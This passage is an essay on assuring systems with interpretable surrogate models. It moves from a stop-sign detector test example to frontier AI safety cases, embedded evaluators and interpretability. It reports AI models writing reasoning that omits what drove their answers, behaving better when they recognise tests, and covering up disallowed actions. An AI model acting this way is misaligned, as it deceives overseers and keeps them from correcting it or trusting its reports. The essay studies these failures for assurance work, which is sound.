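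Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, while ambient light, obscuration and damage have three. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins does not specify how many images each viable one needs. Suppose all of them are viable, and the developer wants to show with 95 percent confidence that the detector finds at least 95 percent of stop signs in each. If it finds the sign in all n independent images of a combination, the required number is:

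**0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 59**

For all the combinations, the developer needs 1,728 × 59 = 101,952 images. That is almost twice the size of Hawkins's entire dataset.

The images must be independent, so all the video frames from one approach to a sign count as little more than one image.

Even 101,952 images is a minimum. A good detector that finds 99 percent of signs has only a 55 percent chance of finding 59 in a row, so it would fail the test in hundreds of combinations. Allowing one miss would require 93 images per combination.

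The developer therefore fits a decision tree to the detector's results on 10,000 other images. The tree predicts how often the detector finds a sign, and it splits only on fog, glare and obscuration. The developer concludes that rain, ambient light and damage make no difference. That leaves 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 groups, which need 48 × 59 = 2,832 images, 1/36 of the original number.

Merging test cases is normal practice. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a suitable combination of established methods for choosing test cases. One is to define equivalence classes, groups of inputs that the system should handle in the same way. In effect, the tree provides 48 candidate classes. But the methods also include testing at the boundaries of each range and guessing where errors are likely. A tester using either of these would probably try a badly damaged sign in the dark, whatever the tree predicted.

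### What the saving assumes

The saving assumes that the detector meets the requirement in all 36 combinations within each group. Take the group with light fog, no glare and no obscuration. It includes nine pairings of ambient light and damage. Suppose the detector finds 99 percent of signs in eight of them and 70 percent in the ninth, where a severely damaged sign stands in the dark. If all nine are equally common, the average is:

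**(8 × 99% + 70%) / 9 = 95.8%**

The group meets the requirement even though the detector misses nearly a third of the severely damaged signs in the dark. The group average could hide an even worse weakness. If the detector found every sign in 35 of the 36 combinations and none in the last, the average would be 97.2 percent.

A test of 59 images might still expose the problem. If the images cover the nine pairings equally, the chance of at least one miss is 92 percent. The developer could nevertheless pass the group in two ways.

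The first is to use images in which the dangerous pairing is rare, as it probably is on real roads. If the pairing appears in 1 in 100 images instead of 1 in 9, the group passes 46 percent of the time. A detector without the weakness would pass 55 percent of the time, so the test hardly distinguishes the two.

The second is to respond to a few misses with a larger test, which makes it more certain that the group passes but does nothing about the condition that fails. With 5,000 images, the developer would expect about 211 misses and could show with 95 percent confidence that the group's average is above 95 percent. About 167 of those misses would involve severely damaged signs in the dark, but the developer would notice this only after sorting the results by light and damage.

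Suppose only 20 of the tree's 10,000 images show a severely damaged sign in the dark, and the developer required the fitting algorithm to put at least 50 images in every branch. The algorithm could not have made a branch for this pairing even if the detector had missed all 20 signs, so the missing branch is no evidence that the pairing is safe. Overall fidelity would not reveal a 30 percent miss rate for the pairing either, because that amounts to only about six misses among the 20 images.

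The developer can do much better with the same number of images by spreading them evenly over all 1,728 combinations, with one or two images for each. About 315 of the 2,832 images would then show severely damaged signs in the dark. If the weakness exists in all 48 groups, the detector would miss about 94 of those signs, and anyone who sorted the results by light and damage would see the weakness.

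Spreading the test images evenly across combinations could still leave a weakness in just one of them undetected. If the detector missed half the signs in one combination, it would find both signs in two test images from that combination a quarter of the time.

### Recording the remaining doubt

The 95 percent confidence in this example accounts only for random variation in which images were sampled. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* treats this kind of doubt separately from doubt about whether the evidence is complete and whether anyone understands the structure of the problem. Doubt about whether the 48 groups are the right ones belongs to the last two kinds, so the confidence figure does not cover it.

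*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) describes confidence as the absence of doubt, so confidence grows as reviewers eliminate defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation that expresses this as a count, in which "6|7" means that the developer has resolved six of seven defeaters. But the count does not show how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. If the stop-sign argument passed every check except the one for rival surrogates, it would score 6|7, and the open defeater could still invalidate the whole saving.

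An assessor learns more from the type of doubt that remains. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) takes three categories from Bloomfield and Rushby and adds a fourth. All four apply to the stop-sign case:

- Deductiveness doubt concerns the logic of the argument. Detection may vary within a group, so a good average does not imply good results in every combination.
- Evidential doubt concerns the quality of the data. The synthetic images of heavy rain may not look like real rain to the detector.
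- Interior doubt concerns a step that is logically valid but may not suit the context. A rule based on German roads may not hold in Britain.
- Contextual doubt concerns things outside the developer's control, such as a new kind of sticker that vandals put on signs after launch.

Monitoring after launch can help with the last of these. It is a poor way to address the first, because the developer can test dark, damaged signs before launch.

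The assessor should record each open defeater in enough detail for someone else to follow it up. *Defeater Cards* found several defeaters in the literature that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". Its template asks six questions to prevent this. A card for the constructed case might read:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What does the defeater challenge? | The claim that rain, ambient light and damage do not affect detection |
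| Why is it plausible? | The tree's data has 20 images of severely damaged signs in the dark, and a branch needs 50 |
| Who raised it? | An assessor with experience in testing camera systems |
| When does it apply? | At night, and again after each retraining |
| Where does it apply? | The stop-sign detector, in all 48 groups |
| How should the developer respond? | Spread the test images evenly, sort the results by light and damage, and record any remaining risk |

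*Defeater Cards* warns of "defeater hacking", in which a developer resolves many minor defeaters and leaves out the serious ones, so a set of completed cards can still mislead. Assessors can guard against this by writing their own list of defeaters before reading the developer's.

### Three verdicts

The assessor accepts the tree for choosing tests, where a wrong suggestion does little harm, as long as the developer also tests some randomly chosen combinations. This use suits early development. Diemert (2022) notes in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* that the evidence needed to convince people during prototyping differs from the evidence an assessor needs later. The assessor would withdraw acceptance if the suggested tests revealed no more misses per 100 images than the random ones.

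The assessor also accepts the tree as support alongside direct tests, provided the developer spreads the 2,832 images evenly across the pairings of light and damage and reports the results for each pairing. The safety claim then rests on the images, which would show how the detector performs in each pairing even without the tree. If the detector found all of the roughly 315 signs in a pairing, its miss rate there would be below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The tree adds a modest reason to think the developer understands where the remaining misses occur. That reason would disappear if an equally accurate tree split on damage instead of glare, if the developer had adjusted the tree after seeing the test results, or if the car ran a later version of the detector.

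The assessor rejects the tree as a replacement for direct tests. Without the tree, nothing justifies treating 36 combinations as one, and one or two images per combination are too few to show that each one meets a 95 percent requirement.

This verdict could change if there were a reason in the system's design why a condition cannot matter. Hawkins's system processes images before they reach the detector, and this stage might reject those that are too dark. If it reliably rejected every image in the "dark" category and the car then switched to a safe fallback, the detector would face only 1,152 combinations. The developer would have to test the rejection and the fallback, but the argument for leaving out darkness would no longer depend on the tree.

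Direct evidence that detection is equally good throughout each group would also change the verdict. The developer could use software to produce versions of each of the 59 scenes in a group, covering all 36 combinations of rain, light and damage. Across the 48 groups, the 2,832 original scenes would yield 101,952 images, with 59 separate scenes in every combination. The developer would still have to show that the detector responds the same way to artificial darkness and damage as to real darkness and damage, for example by photographing severely damaged signs at night. If the results held up, they would support the requirement in every combination without the tree.

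## What carries over to safety cases for frontier AI models

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers cannot check them line by line, just as a carmaker cannot check a pedestrian detector that way, and some offer interpretable surrogate models as evidence about them. Most of the lessons from driving apply to these surrogates, but several things that make a car easier to assess have no equivalent in a language model.

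### Who writes the safety cases and who examines them

In 2024, Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. proposed safety cases for frontier models, citing their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Buhl et al. write in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

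Developers publish different kinds of safety documents. In 2025 Google DeepMind released a structured argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic publishes risk reports, and the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) has published a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match.

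Outside evaluators often used to see only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot exercise, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That autumn, two of the developers invited evaluators into their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team of six. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as details of model architecture.

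OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes others:

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | A notable limit |
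|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test four claims about whether models subvert their developers' intentions | Needs OpenAI's attestation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
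| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce states that it does not have the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz point out the difference. However, Transluce will see safety case documents and can report which of its requests OpenAI declined.

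Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. In November 2026 the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about redactions in a METR report on AI research at Anthropic. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the missing information and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. A European vehicle authority, by contrast, can inspect a carmaker's confidential safety analysis. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

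### Replacement models in circuit tracing

The closest counterpart of a surrogate is the "replacement model", which Anthropic's Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It imitates some of a language model's internal steps as well as its output. Researchers build one as follows:

1. A language model has many layers. Each contains a block of neurons that processes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The researchers record what goes into and comes out of these blocks on a large amount of text.
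2. They train a second network, called a transcoder, to predict the outputs from the inputs. It has a very large number of units called "features", and training penalises it for using many at once, so only a few are active on any token.
3. They label features by looking at the passages that activate them. One feature might respond to Texas.
4. They run the language model with the transcoder in place of the original blocks. They keep the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens.

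The largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model matched the original's most likely next token in about half of cases. By the earlier disagreement inequality, that is far too low to support a safety property. Even if someone proved that the replacement's most likely token was never harmful, the original's could be harmful in up to about half of cases.

To explain a single prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction at every layer and token:

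**original block's output = sum of the active features' contributions + error term**

They also fix the attention patterns at their values for that prompt. The corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly, but this is no evidence of fidelity, because the error term is by definition whatever the features missed. If an important step happens in the error term, a reader sees only that something unexplained affected the answer. Fixing the attention patterns also means the explanation omits why the model attended to one word rather than another.

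The result is a graph with arrows from feature to feature. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". The researchers then replaced the original model's internal signal for Texas with the one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This kind of test matters more than the match rate because it checks the explanation on the model itself. However, the researchers found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

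Developers have made fairly modest claims based on such graphs. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document published with the model, Anthropic used them to investigate why the model sometimes worked out one answer to a problem and then wrote another. This is like explaining a known error in a driving component, which does not show that the component is safe.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable parts. The team now concentrates on work likely to help safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

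### Reading the neurons themselves

Researchers built transcoders because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this impression was largely mistaken and that researchers can study a network directly instead of training a second model to approximate it. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job. The argument resembles Rudin's objection that people don't need a surrogate if they can read the original model.

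*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) supports part of this. It reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in an open model makes the word "John" more likely, whether the text is about the Gospel writer or about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The usual automated description of that neuron, based on what activates it, does not mention John.

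That example still needs a transfer step. Only the neuron, not its description, is part of the real model, so someone has to check that the description is accurate.

Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also measured how many neurons a model needs for each token. In the parts of one open model that they tested, they switched off all but the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons for each token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold, so people have more neurons to interpret in larger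 models. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether these results hold for their unreleased models.

A small rise in average loss can also hide large errors on the tokens that matter. Suppose the loss is normally 2 units per token, measured with natural logarithms. A 2.9 percent rise is then 0.058 units. If the whole rise came from one token in 100, the loss on those tokens would increase by 5.8 units, making the correct token about 330 times less likely. Those could be the tokens a model uses to refuse a dangerous request.

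### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Like the sentences from the driving models described earlier, this text is easy to read but may leave out what determined the outcome. Assessors still rely on it. METR and Transluce both negotiated access to the raw reasoning, which developers usually do not show to users.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning mentions what changed their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Circuit tracing found a similar mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the approximate sum while another computed the last digit.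 But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one.

The hint experiment is limited because a model can use a hint without writing anything down. On a long problem, the model may be unable to reach the answer unless it writes out the intermediate steps. The text then contains some of the actual computation, so written reasoning is better evidence about tasks that a model cannot do without writing out the steps.

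The range of such tasks is shrinking. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Apollo Research will examine four claims at OpenAI, including the claim that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Evidence that this claim holds for one model would not establish that it holds for its successor.

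### How the lessons from driving hold up

The advice to state the claim first carries over with little change, but developers have not always followed it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that six reviewers found no definition of "severe harm" in Google DeepMind's case, so they wrote their own, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They couldn't tell whether "the model" included the language model's tools, memory and guardrails. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. Apollo Research's claims are narrower. One is that training did not incentivise subversion, and a reviewer can say what evidence would refute that.

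Measuring fidelity on dangerous cases is just as necessary but harder. A match rate on ordinary text is weak evidence of what happens when a model has an opportunity to do damage. Real failures could serve as test cases. Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have carried out cyber exploits against real targets and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Developers could give an interpretability team unlabeled records of such incidents mixed with harmless records, and report how many incidents the team identified. There are few incidents, so even a perfect score would leave a wide margin of error.

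The lesson about keeping direct evidence needs more adjustment, because behavioural tests of a language model can mislead. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined "unlearning", which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Unlearned models score worse on questions about that knowledge, which seems to support the claim that they are safer. Readable evidence from the neurons correctly undermined that claim by showing that most of the methods tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

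Finding hidden knowledge refutes the claim that it is gone, but failing to find any is weaker evidence for that claim, because the researchers may have looked in the wrong place. Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a developer who wants the best detector would usually choose a less readable one.

Rechecking after every update matters more for frontier models than for cars. The reviewers of DeepMind's case point out that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence the case relies on, since those abilities also make the product more useful. They recommend that a case state how long it is valid and what observation would invalidate it. In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind instead assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next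 regular test will not reach the dangerous level either.

Checks at release may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development. Unlike a car's detector, which does nothing outside the laboratory until someone installs it, a language model may already be working inside the company while it is still in training. Shone and Dunlap's method of comparing each neuron before and after further training could make it easier to recheck a model often. In their tests, it helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

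### What a car has and a language model lacks

**A bounded operating domain.** A surrogate's test inputs have to represent the operational design domain (ODD), and a general-purpose model has no ODD. DeepMind's case covers "internal deployment", which could mean one research team or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. A developer can define a narrower use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. An assessor can list what that agent may read, change and run, but not every request it might receive.

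**Exposure data.** Waymo could compare millions of driverless miles with insurance claims from human drivers. No such record exists for catastrophes caused by AI, and collecting one would mean letting them happen. Bloomfield and Rushby note that learning from failures is a reasonable strategy only where some failures are acceptable. Years of harmless use of earlier models are also weak evidence about a new model that can do things they could not.

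Automated driving has a physical safety envelope that a software company lacks. A simple checker can compute a car's stopping distance, and in many situations braking is a safe response. DeepMind's argument relies on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers dispute this with two accidents. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In both cases, access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause severe harm, without anyone trying to hide anything.

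A safety case for a language model needs tests that the model does not recognise, because it may behave better when it knows it is being tested. A pedestrian detector may respond differently to synthetic images, but it cannot recognise a test. Suppose a language model passes 3,000 independent tests but recognises 2,900 of them. Only the other 100 are good evidence about its behaviour in use, and the assessor usually doesn't know which 100 they are. By the 3/n rule, 100 passes put the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for 3,000.

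Interpretability can help check whether a frontier model behaves better because it recognises a test, a use it does not have in driving. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an experiment that suppressed internal signals associated with recognising a test. Misbehaviour became more common in some of the tests, which suggests that the ordinary results had been too favourable. The experiment depends on having found the right signals, so it can expose a problem more convincingly than it can rule one out.

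### Do safety cases suit frontier models?

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think the safety-case method can carry over to frontier AI, but that AI researchers have borrowed the name without much of the practice. Engineers argue that an aircraft engine is safe based on decisions they made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of that argument. Many proposed cases for AI models start when the model is finished and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. One published template places evidence directly under a claim about cyberattacks, with no argument connecting them. A surrogate-based safety case should have its transfer step at that point.

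Barrett and colleagues take a more favourable view of imperfect models. They call useful simplifications "felicitous falsehoods", a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and ask developers to show that each is true enough for the decision at hand. A replacement model that matches the original half the time could be good enough for choosing what to examine next but not for deciding on release. They also warn that AI-generated safety documents can look coherent without any person understanding them. Companies that build on frontier models, including any carmaker that put one in its vehicles, would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, but developers do not currently provide one.

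Others doubt that safety cases help at all, and Feakins and colleagues discuss two such criticisms. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer can stop testing once it has one compelling argument. Feakins and colleagues answer that good practice already requires evidence throughout a system's life, and that the military standard Bowen and colleagues cite does not allow testing to stop at release.

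That is a fair reply about how safety cases are supposed to work, but Greenblatt's worry is about what happens when a company has to argue for something it already wants to release. The fairwashing experiments give some reason to share that worry, since they show how easily someone can pick a flattering surrogate. As a partial remedy, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors review the raw evaluation results as well as the safety case. Embedded assessors could do this if developers let them see the unfavourable results too.
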